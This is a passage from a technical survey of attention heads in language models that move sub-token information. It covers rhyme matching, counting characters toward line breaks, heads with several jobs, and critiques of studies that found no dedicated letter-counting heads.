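Feature attributions explained the match. The main query-side feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head therefore attended to a place where a line had ended on the same sound. It then did ordinary copying, reading a feature for a line break and writing one that makes a line break the likely next token.

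This differs from the phoneme mover head, which always reads from the word to be rhymed and copies its sound. In the Claude head, the sound affects the attention weights but isn't part of what the head copies. An invented example shows why this matters. Two earlier lines end in "dream" and "night", and the head can read from either line break or from the start-of-text token, whose value vector is zero. Suppose that $e^{\text{score}}$ is 91 for a line break after a rhyming word, 1 for any other line break and 8 for the start token. The weights are then:

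| Current word | Break after "dream" | Break after "night" | Start of text | Line-break signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gleam | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| flight | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| glass | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The output is the same for "gleam" and "flight", although they sound different, and changes only for "glass", which doesn't rhyme with either line. A later layer could use this signal to tell that some rhyme exists, but not to identify the shared sound or choose a rhyming word. The phoneme mover head's output would have to differ between "gleam" and "flight", because it carries the sound itself.

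Patching could distinguish the two mechanisms. Replacing only the values in the Claude head with those from a poem with different rhymes should change little, because the values carry the same line-break information in both poems. Replacing the queries or keys should redirect the head's attention. In the phoneme mover head, replacing the values should change the rhyme.

The Claude head does depend on another head for information about sound. A line break has no sound of its own, so the feature for a line break after an "ee" sound must use information that an earlier head brought from "dream". That head could have carried the sound itself, or the word's identity for an MLP to convert into a sound. The circuit that Luger and colleagues draw for the rhyme-matching head includes only the four features described above, not this earlier step.

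The evidence for the head is a readable attention pattern and an attribution that fits it. No ablation shows how much the model's line breaks depend on the head. Rhyme may be only one of several things such heads match. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match translations, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

### Why these tasks suit individual heads

Each of these tasks requires moving one property of one word to one position. This holds even for a three-letter acronym, because the model writes it one letter at a time and each step requires only one initial. An attention head is well suited to this because it can put most of its attention on a single token and copy information from it.

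The property also has to be in a form that a head can extract. A head copies a linear function of the vector it reads, so it can extract a property that lies along a direction in that vector but can't do a more complicated calculation. Linear probes can recover first letters and phonemes from embeddings, which suggests that a head could extract either in one step. Later letters seem harder to extract linearly, and the weaker results for last letters in Llama 3.1 are consistent with this.

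Models are fairly good at these tasks, though not equally good. Pythia-12B named the first letter 91% of the time, while Llama-3.2-1B had a correct rhyme among its top ten tokens for only 55 of the 100 words. This kind of research needs models that can do the task at least some of the time, because patching can't locate a mechanism for an answer the model never gives.

Finally, these heads deliver content that is very close to the answer. A letter mover writes the letter that the model should output, and the phoneme mover head raises the logits of tokens with the right sound. The logit lens can detect these outputs directly, but it could miss a letter that later layers still had to process. Acronyms and rhymes may therefore be the clearest examples partly because they are the easiest to detect.

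## Heads that count characters to the end of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where the next line break goes, although its input contains neither token lengths nor the line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. For an acronym or a rhyme, a model needs one property of one word at a time, but the length of a line is the sum of the lengths of all its tokens, so heads have to collect information from many positions.

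In the main example, lines can hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues re-wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

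### Adding up token lengths

Haiku's embeddings already contain the length of each token. Gurnee and colleagues compared the embeddings of tokens from 1 to 14 characters long and found that the vectors for successive lengths lie roughly on a circle, with a wave in a third direction. These three directions capture 70% of the variation between lengths.

A simple model shows how one head could add the lengths up. The head puts all its attention on the last newline by default, and each token since then takes a share $a$. After $j$ tokens, the newline has $1 - aj$ left. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and each other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction $u$, scaled by its length $\ell_t$. The output is

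$$(1 - aj)\cdot 0 + \sum_{t=1}^{j} a\,\ell_t\,u = a\,L\,u$$

where $L$ is the number of characters in the line so far. With $a = 0.05$, and assuming that each word is one token, the example line starts like this:

| Current token | Characters so far | Attention on the newline | Output along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| with | 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| atomic | 19 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
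| number | 26 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The newline's share reaches zero after $1/a$ tokens, here 20, so the head can't count any further. A smaller $a$ would cover longer lines, but each character would change the output by less, making neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

Because softmax normalizes the attention weights, each token gets exactly $a$ only if, after $j$ tokens, the newline's $e^{\text{score}}$ is $1/a - j$ times that of any other token. For $a = 1/20$, that is 19 times after one token, 10 times after ten and equal after nineteen, so the newline's score has to fall as the line grows. If the score stayed constant, each new token would reduce the attention on the earlier tokens as well as on the newline, and the output would level off near the average token length.

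### Heads with different ranges

The real heads work somewhat like this, but they start counting at different distances from the newline. Each head $h$ attends only to the newline for the first $s_h$ tokens of a line. It then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r_h$. If $w$ is the share of attention still on the newline and $\mu$ is the average token length, the head's estimate of the line's length is roughly

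$$\mu\,\big(s_h + (1 - w)\,r_h\big) + \text{a correction for token length}$$

One first-layer head attends to the newline for about four tokens, and meanwhile promotes counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must have at least about eight tokens. At about five characters per token, including spaces, the head's default estimate is 40 characters. If the tokens it attends to are shorter than four characters, it promotes counts of 10 to 35 instead and suppresses those above 40. Longer tokens have the opposite effect.

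Such a head gives a coarse estimate, because it can't distinguish a line of 15 tokens from one of 30. Other heads cover the later parts of the line. In an invented example with three heads, the table shows how much attention each has moved away from the newline:

| Tokens since the newline | Head A | Head B | Head C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
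| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |

The sum distinguishes all six lengths, though no single head does. Without head B, lines of 12, 16 and 20 tokens would all give the same sum, and lines of 24 and 28 tokens would give the sums that normally indicate 16 and 20. Lines of up to 12 tokens would be unaffected, so an ablation averaged over many line widths could understate head B's effect.

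In Haiku, the outputs of the five most important first-layer heads predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of eleven, raised this to 0.97. The second-layer heads also use token lengths, but they can refine the rough count from the first layer. Attention outputs affected the count about four times as much as MLP outputs did.

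The number of tokens in a line already predicts its length well, so these figures don't prove that the heads use information about characters. Suppose token lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, and lines run to 150 characters, or about 30 tokens. Multiplying the number of tokens by their average length would then give an $R^2$ of about 0.95 without any information about individual tokens.

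The weights provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues passed the average embedding for each token length through the heads' value and output matrices. Tokens shorter than about four characters lowered the estimate, and longer ones raised it. Most of these heads also attend more to longer tokens. So the heads carry sub-token information, although much of the count may come from the number of tokens.

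### Why the count lies on a curve

Haiku places the 150 possible counts along a twisting curve. After the first few layers, six directions capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for these counts. Neighbouring counts are similar but still distinguishable, and no vector has to be very long. If Haiku stored the count as the length of a vector along one direction, as the simple model does, the vector for 150 would have to be enormous compared with the vector for 1 to keep all the counts clearly apart. Probes trained after the second layer were typically off by about five characters, so the representation isn't exact.

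A single head can't easily build such a curve. Its output is a weighted mixture of the vectors it reads, so the output can't have much more curvature than they do. In the first layer, each counting head's output stays close to a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of these outputs. Heads in the second layer read from this curve, and their outputs are curved.

### Comparing the line with its width

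The model also needs the width of the earlier lines. Each newline token stores the length of the line before it. Haiku computes this length with a similar mechanism but a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest one or an average that favours recent lines.

Later heads, called boundary heads, compare the current character count $i$ with the line width $k$. A boundary head's query depends on $i$, and its key at the newline depends on $k$. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform these vectors, a count and a slightly larger width have a similarity near 1. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A randomly chosen head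 from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

This comparison wouldn't work if each number were a distance along a single direction, because the attention score would then be proportional to their product. A count of 42 in a 50-character line would score $42 \times 50 = 2100$, while a count of 60 in a 100-character line would score 6000 despite having much more room left. On a circle, a head can compare the numbers by rotating one of them. If each character corresponds to 2.4 degrees and the head rotates the count forward by eight characters, the score is proportional to

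$$\cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big)$$

That gives 1 for the 50-character line, which has 8 characters left, and 0.23 for the 100-character line, which has 40 left. Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but its boundary heads use the same principle.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in a line. The first of the three that Gurnee and colleagues describe produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes all the values in this range. After finding only the first head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that there would be more.

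The model predicts whether the line will break by combining the space left with the length of the word it is about to predict. Near the end of the network, these two quantities lie in almost perpendicular sets of directions, so a linear rule can determine whether the word fits. On real text, such a rule predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. In the aluminium example, a feature for predicting "aluminum" and a feature for an approaching boundary both activate a later feature that makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

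### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the character count by removing the directions that encode it from the residual stream at one early layer. Prediction got much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect. Removing the directions that encode the number of characters remaining in the line also worsened prediction mainly where the next token was a newline.

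They also changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminium prompt, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The researchers intervened in three adjacent early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six directions that represent the character count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar change to the representation of the characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

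Both experiments are good evidence that the model uses the count, but they don't show how much line-breaking would suffer without any particular head.

On ordinary text, some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the string "@@" instead. In records of changes to computer code, this string marks another place, besides the newline, where the model might need to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer predicted a newline.

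They then tried 180 two-character strings. The original probability of a newline was 0.79, and most strings lowered it only moderately, leaving the newline as the top prediction. A few strings, mostly related to code or delimiters, lowered it much more. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more. This fits the proposed mechanism, but a string like "}}" could also make a line break less likely by making the text look like code. Restoring the heads' original attention patterns while leaving the string in place would distinguish between the two explanations.

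### Line-breaking in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar counts in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the line breaks, and Pythia-410M predicted 64%. The GPT-2 models predicted at most 20%. The largest of them is several times the size of Pythia-410M, so the difference probably comes more from training data than from size.

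In every model that T-Tech probed, the count was clearest somewhere after the first two layers. The best result was an $R^2$ of 0.87 at layer 11 of Gemma-2-9B, whereas a linear probe on Haiku reached 0.985 after the second layer. The open models may therefore assemble the count more slowly or differently. T-Tech didn't examine individual heads, so it isn't known whether these models divide the count among heads as Haiku does.

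Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for heads that twist the vectors for other ordered quantities, such as the indentation level of computer code. Their twist score is 0 when a head's query matrix preserves the relative distances between the vectors for different values, and it rises as the matrix rearranges them. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, but 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma models. In Qwen, the strongest heads for indentation kept the levels largely in order, but the strongest heads for the size of numbers did not keep the numbers in order.

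The ratio of the strongest head's score to the average was about the same in all three models, which suggests that Qwen's scores are high because its heads twist more in general, not because of a few specialists. Bassi and Tomar measured effects on probes rather than on the models' predictions, so a twist score alone doesn't show that a model uses a head to compare two quantities.

### One line-width head with three jobs

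The line-breaking study mostly looked at heads on text chosen for the task. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine one of Haiku's line-width heads on ordinary text. At a newline, this head attends to the previous newline and helps compute the length of the line between them. It also does two things that have nothing to do with line width:

- Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
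- The tokenizer splits long words such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from "ability" to "interpret", as a subword merging head would.

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined. To check whether they were distinct, the researchers took pairs of tokens for which the head had a large output and plotted the queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. All three plots showed a separate cluster for each behaviour.

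The clusters could partly reflect the tokens themselves. A newline, a three-digit number and the end of a word have very different embeddings, so their queries might form separate clusters even if the head treated them alike. But the same method produced one continuous cloud for a different head, which helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions and does several related things.

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the line-width head has several unrelated functions, but they describe the plots as a way to generate hypotheses. A stronger test would be to find weights for three single-behaviour heads that together reproduce the original head's output.

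When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed this cut-off. The attributions matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers don't explain the cut-off.

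### Shared heads and divided jobs

The head can do three jobs without its output being ambiguous. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so a neuron with several meanings needs other neurons to show which one applies. A head can write in many directions, so it can put information about a year in one and information about line width in another, and later layers can read them separately. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head separates information this way without help from other heads.

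If ablating the head made line-breaking worse, that would show that the model needs the head for a character task, but not that the head does only that task. The ablation might also impair the model's handling of dates and long words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that ablating a head with several functions can show that the head matters without showing which function matters. This head does its three jobs at different kinds of token, so researchers could ablate its output only at newlines and leave the other two jobs intact.

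The counting heads raise the opposite problem, since several of them share one job. Researchers can describe each head's range, but only the heads' combined output gives an accurate count. Each line-breaking head is still interpretable on its own, so Luger and colleagues distinguish this case from behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. They know of no confirmed example of such behaviour in a large language model.

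*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a possible example in a model with 67 million parameters. One component of the key weights responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, and it interacts with a query component active on nearly every token. Together they make most of the layer's heads attend more to these boundaries. Some heads read from boundaries a few tokens back, while another reads from boundaries much further away. The heads' value and output matrices mostly read from different directions, so they may copy different information from the same token. The evidence for this mechanism comes from the weights and from individual prompts, and the paper doesn't test whether the model uses it to track line length.

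## Letter counting, where no dedicated head was found

Some heads carry a first letter or a rhyme sound from a word to the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues searched models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for heads that do the same with letter counts, for example from "apple" to "is" in "The number of p's in apple is". They concluded in April 2026 that attention heads don't specialise in routing character information.

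### Two ways of not counting

The tests covered two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with and without instruction tuning. The main test had 10,000 prompts built from several templates, with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as the right answer. Each model had to give the number as its next token.

The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Llama 3.2-3B gave the three answers about equally often, whatever the word. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, which is right for a third of a balanced set.

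Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and scored around 40%, which Datta and colleagues call close to random. It's unclear whether the 10,000 prompts were balanced for these models. If they were, 40% would suggest a weak ability to count, because luck would rarely move the score by more than one point. Datta and colleagues attribute the slightly higher score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to its habit of answering 1, since most letters in natural words occur only once, but that habit can't help on a balanced set.

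The models did worse on vowels, on words with more tokens, and on letters at the start or end of a word. The preference for 1 could produce these differences, although Datta and colleagues treat them as facts about what is difficult for models. If a model always answers 1, its accuracy on any group of words is the share of that group for which 1 is correct. A letter that both starts and ends a word occurs at least twice, so such a model gets all of those words wrong. Long words repeat letters more often than short ones and tend to have more tokens.

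### Where the count can be read

For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to read the count from the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on the position:

| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token of the word | Above 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word | Above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt | Below 80% throughout |

The small drop between the first two rows suggests the model combines the letters of several tokens fairly well. The drop at the end of the prompt suggests some information doesn't reach that position. The probes worked whether or not the model's answer was right, so the researchers conclude that models encode the count but fail to use it.

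However, the probes don't show that the model has counted anything. The vector for "apple" contains information about its spelling in every context, so a probe for p's might work equally well there if the prompt were about a's. At "is", a probe could succeed because a head has delivered the identity of "apple" and the probe computes the count from that. Applying the probe for p's to prompts about another letter would settle this, but Datta and colleagues don't report that control. If the probe did just as well, the vector would contain the word's spelling rather than the answer to the question.

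In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) probed Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in a similar way, using the residual stream at a string's last token to predict how often each character occurs in the string. The score was low at the embedding and rose sharply in the first two or three layers, which is what we would expect if early heads bring in information from the string's earlier tokens. The probes did best on ordinary words and special symbols, worse on misspelled words and worst on random letters, so they may depend partly on what the model has learned about familiar words. Hou and colleagues didn't examine individual heads.

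### Patching the heads

To find the heads that bring the count to "is", Datta and colleagues patched heads one at a time, using three kinds of corrupted prompt:

| What changes | Prompt | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The number of a's in apple is | 1 |
| The word | The number of a's in ada is | 2 |
| The letter | The number of p's in apple is | 2 |
| Both | The number of p's in ada is | 0 |

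Changing the word tests for heads that bring information from "apple", while changing the letter tests for heads that bring information about which letter to count. Changing both can reveal heads that matter only when the word and the letter match.

Patching whole layers showed that, from the middle layers onward, information moves from the word and the letter to later positions, so some heads must be moving it. But no head stood out, and restoration of less than 5% was scattered across many layers. The researchers also found no interpretable attention patterns among the heads that met their cut-off of 0.3. They think the information is fragmented across many heads and may therefore reach the last token incomplete.

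The two figures are hard to reconcile, since a head that restores less than 5% can't also restore 30%. Perhaps the 5% is an average over prompts and the 0.3 applies to individual ones. But the paper's average gives extra weight to large scores. A head that scored 0.3 on one prompt pair in a hundred and 0.02 on the rest would average

$$\frac{0.3^2 + 99 \times 0.02^2}{0.3 + 99 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.1296}{2.28} \approx 0.057$$

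which is already above 5%. To stay below that, a head would have to reach 0.3 even more rarely, or do harm on other prompts. Datta and colleagues don't say how many heads met the cut-off. If only a handful did, the lack of interpretable patterns among them is weak evidence about the rest.

The main results for Qwen2.5-3B average each head's score over 1,000 prompt pairs. The paper reports the same general pattern in every model, but the appendix heatmaps for the Llama and Gemma models average only 100 pairs, and the paper doesn't discuss any individual head in those models. With 100 pairs spread over many words and letters, a head that helps with only a few letters would be easy to miss.

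### Late layers and the wrong answer

Restoring the clean output of one head in Qwen2.5-3B, head 4 of layer 32, consistently made the score worse, by 10% to 15%. Datta and colleagues describe it as a final-layer head, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. If the numbering starts at 0, as is usual in the software they used, layer 32 is the fourth from last. The head may well lower the right answer's score, but its effect isn't evidence for their claim about final-layer heads.

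That claim comes from the logit lens. They took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the final layer's heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2-3B, the final MLP widened it by 7.5 points and the final heads by only 0.2. Datta and colleagues call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the right answer.

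The gap starts near zero because the logit lens gives little probability to any digit in early layers. It ends above zero on every prompt because the study used only prompts that the model answered incorrectly. The gap therefore had to widen somewhere, and only where it widened is informative.

A wider gap also doesn't mean that the right answer lost anything. In an invented example, the correct count is 2:

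| | P("1") | P("2") | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final layer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After the final layer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The gap between the wrong answer and the right one grows by 28 points even though the right answer's probability more than doubles. An MLP that always promotes "1" could produce this result, and it would help whenever the answer is 1. The researchers chose this measure because it captures both a rise in the wrong answer and a fall in the right one, but that also means it can't distinguish promoting the wrong answer from suppressing the right one. They could distinguish them by tracking the right answer's logit and including prompts that the model gets right.

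A more direct test would be to remove the late components and see whether the model counts better. Datta and colleagues don't report one, but similar experiments exist for counting whole words or list items. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. According to the logit lens, 10 was the top-ranked number after layers 24 and 25, and then the MLP in layer 26 replaced it with 14, so a late component does seem to displace a right answer in this case.

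The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is weaker. The model's leading answer was 12 before a late MLP changed it to 8, so the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another. Venkatesh also found that probes could read the right count almost perfectly, but the prompts differed only in the number of apples, so a probe that detected prompt length would have done equally well.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven models on lists of 3 to 15 items. Probes on the last layer recovered the true length in 85% to 96% of the cases that a model got wrong. Several models often gave a nearby even number for lists of odd length. Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 repaired 20% to 25% of these failures in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B. Across all lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen 2.5-32B's answers but spoiled 182. An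 MLP that looks harmful on a model's errors can therefore be useful overall, and Datta and colleagues measured late suppression only on errors.

*Count Me If You Can* gives better support for late interference. In two models of about 30 billion parameters, suppressing certain late MLP blocks improved counting when the count was high. This result may not carry over to letters, because a model has to extract letters from inside a token before it can count them.

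### Whether there was a route to find

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that patching and probing may miss subtle, distributed interactions. Another explanation, which they don't consider, is that models unable to count letters may have no working route for letter counts. The acronym and rhyme studies avoided this problem because their models could do the task at least some of the time.

Qwen2.5-3B seems to lack a general ability to count selected items. In Venkatesh's experiments, it counted ten apples correctly but still answered 10 when a banana replaced the fifth apple. Counting the p's in "apple" resembles the second problem, since the model has to ignore the other letters.

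Qwen and Gemma's tendency to answer 1 might instead reflect partial knowledge. Embeddings contain good information about whether a letter is present, so a model could answer 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present. On a test where the only correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, this would look like a fixed preference for 1. Patching could also miss a head that signals the letter's presence, because "apple" and "ada" both contain an a and the head's signal would be the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Adding words without the letter to the counting test would show whether the models distinguish 0 from 1.

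At least one of the models may count better under other conditions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on a letter-counting task in *Broken Tokens?*, far above its score here. The two tests may differ, however, in how often the answer was 1 and in how much the model could write before answering. A search for counting heads would be more informative with prompts the model usually answers correctly.

### The filter on prompt pairs

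Datta and colleagues kept only prompt pairs with a clean logit difference above zero and a gap above 0.5. For models that prefer 1, this filter probably keeps mostly pairs whose clean answer is 1.

Suppose the clean prompt asks how many a's are in "apple" and the corrupted prompt asks the same about "ada". The logit of "1" is higher than those of "2" and "3" by 1.5 in the clean run and by 0.8 in the corrupted run. The pair passes the filter because 1.5 is above zero and the difference between the runs is 0.7. But the model answers 1 in both runs, which is wrong for "ada".

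A head would score high on this pair if it made the model more confident in the answer 1. It might do that by carrying letter information or something related to the count, such as the word's length. When only the letter changes, a head could score well without using the word if the model has learned that some letters repeat more often than others.

The filter excludes pairs for which the model's preferences hardly change, so the remaining pairs don't reflect bias alone. But Datta and colleagues don't report how many pairs passed or how often the clean answer was 1. Using equal numbers of pairs with clean answers of 1, 2 and 3, and reporting their scores separately, would show how much the bias matters. A model that never prefers 2 or 3 would have no pairs with those clean answers, which would itself explain why patching found no counting heads.

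### Heads that share the work

Testing heads one at a time can also miss a group of specialised heads. Suppose five heads each copy the count from the word to "is". In the corrupted run, they all copy 2, and patching one head changes only that head's count to 1.

| Heads patched | Counts that arrive | Score if later layers average them | Score if later layers follow the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
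| None | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| All five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the five heads in this example carries only letter counts, but none scores above 0.2 alone because the other four still deliver the corrupted count. With twenty such heads and averaging, each would score 0.05, close to the scattered effects that Datta and colleagues observed. General-purpose heads that each pass on a little letter information could also produce those effects, and single-head scores can't distinguish the two cases.

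The rhyme heads in Llama 3.2 and the character-counting heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide a task among themselves in similar ways. A natural next step would therefore be to test groups of heads, using the method from a study of a different counting task.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long passage. Instead of choosing heads by their individual effects, they looked at how each head attends from the position where the model answers. If a head gives the $N$ records a total weight of $M$, and record $j$ gets a share $p_j$ of that total, the head's score is

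$$B = \frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j$$

The term $e^H$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. With four records, a head scores 0.8 if it puts 0.2 of its attention on each, and 0.2 if it puts 0.8 on one record and none on the others.

Ablating the top 32 heads together in Qwen3-8B changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, ablating the top six heads changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. These heads clearly matter for counting, but they may retrieve records for any question about those records.

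For letters inside one token, the heads wouldn't need to spread their attention, because the information is all at one position. Researchers could instead rank heads by how much information each moves from the word to "is", then ablate them in groups of increasing size. After each ablation, they could ask the model what the same words mean, to test whether the heads specialise in letters.

A count can also depend on very few heads. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies how a model keeps a sentence to a requested length. Only three heads in layer 18 sent noticeable output from the word naming the unit of length to later positions, and their combined output grew steadily until just before the target. The paper calls them countdown heads. The size of a head's output doesn't prove that the model needs that head, but Datta and colleagues didn't find such regular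 behaviour for letters.

### What makes letters hard to count

Behavioural tests show which words models miscount letters in, and so what information a counting route would have to deliver. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words. Errors depended on how many letters a word had, and especially on how many of them occurred more than once, but not on how common the word or its tokens were. This would make sense if models were better at detecting whether a letter is present than how often it occurs, since presence alone gives the right count for every letter that occurs once.

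Tokenization seems to matter less for counting than people often assume. Uzan and Pinter found only a weak correlation between correct counts and the way a word splits into tokens. Word length and the true count mattered more. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes attempts to expose the letters to models by altering words, for example by inserting, swapping or repeating characters. No alteration helped all the models.

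Newer results suggest a larger role for tokens, at least when models count all the characters in a string. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on this task. When the models had no examples in the prompt and no reasoning trace, their accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Random strings with the same number of tokens were easier.

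Those comparisons don't isolate tokenization, because words with more tokens are also longer. Comparing English words and random strings with equal numbers of tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because tokens averaged 3.2 characters in the English words and 1.9 in the random strings. Five tokens would therefore contain about 16 characters in an English word but only 9 or 10 in a random string.

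The overall comparison is fairer because Larni and colleagues matched the random strings to the English words in length for every task except one. Across all tasks, the two kinds of input differed significantly in only 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. Shorter tokens therefore appear to help in some cases, even when they form meaningless strings.

Current open models also do much better than the ones Datta and colleagues studied, though on different questions. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models gave the right length for 69.8% of strings at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Several models were nearly perfect at deciding whether a string contains a given letter. These models would be better places to look for counting heads, if they can also count a given letter without writing anything first.

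### Counting by spelling the word out

Models with a reasoning mode often count letters in several steps. Hou and colleagues found that large reasoning models split tokens into characters in their traces, the text they write before answering. Heads and MLPs then only have to produce one letter at a time, and later heads can read the letters directly from the written tokens. Little letter information may then need to move from "apple" to "is". Datta and colleagues required the answer as the next token, which excluded this method, so their result applies only to immediate answers.

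Spelling things out is effective but uses many more tokens. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, models had to convert text into a log of single keystrokes, including deletions, or reconstruct the text from such a log. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, got 86% of the conversions right but none of the reconstructions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 95% and 94% right, but used an average of 2,102 tokens instead of 21. Smaller models gained less reliably, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored zero in both directions.

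A reasoning trace can also change how heads retrieve what the model is counting. In the task with scattered records, Shan and colleagues found that models answering without a trace read from many records at once. Models with a trace listed the records one by one, and certain heads attended mainly to whichever record came next. Averaged over all passage lengths and counts, the trace raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Heads might likewise read a spelled-out word one letter at a time, but Shan and colleagues didn't test this.

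*Counting on Thinking* (2026) measured selected heads in four models on sequences of 20, 40 and 60 letters. At the position of the final answer, their attention concentrated on the first and last letters, with or without a reasoning trace. The model may still use the letters in between, since earlier positions could already have gathered information about them.

Each step of the longer method can fail. In a trace from *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), the model first spells "strawberry" as s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r and counts nine letters. It later spells the word correctly and counts ten, but still expresses doubt about the result. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that a version of "strawberry" with an extra r and a distracting remark in brackets misled Gemini in November 2025.

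The final step can go wrong even if the spelling and the running count are right. In an example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model lists the letters of "strawberry" and keeps a correct tally of the r's. With short traces it gives the right answer, but at a length of 20 it answers 6, and at 30 it answers 8. The paper attributes these errors to the final readout picking up a cumulative or recency-weighted count instead of the one requested.

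## Heads that do not route sub-token information

Attention heads have many functions besides moving information about letters, sounds and word pieces. The best-documented of these functions are moving whole tokens and moving information about where a token has appeared before. Most of the heads that do this could work the same way if every token were an arbitrary symbol with no spelling.

### Induction heads

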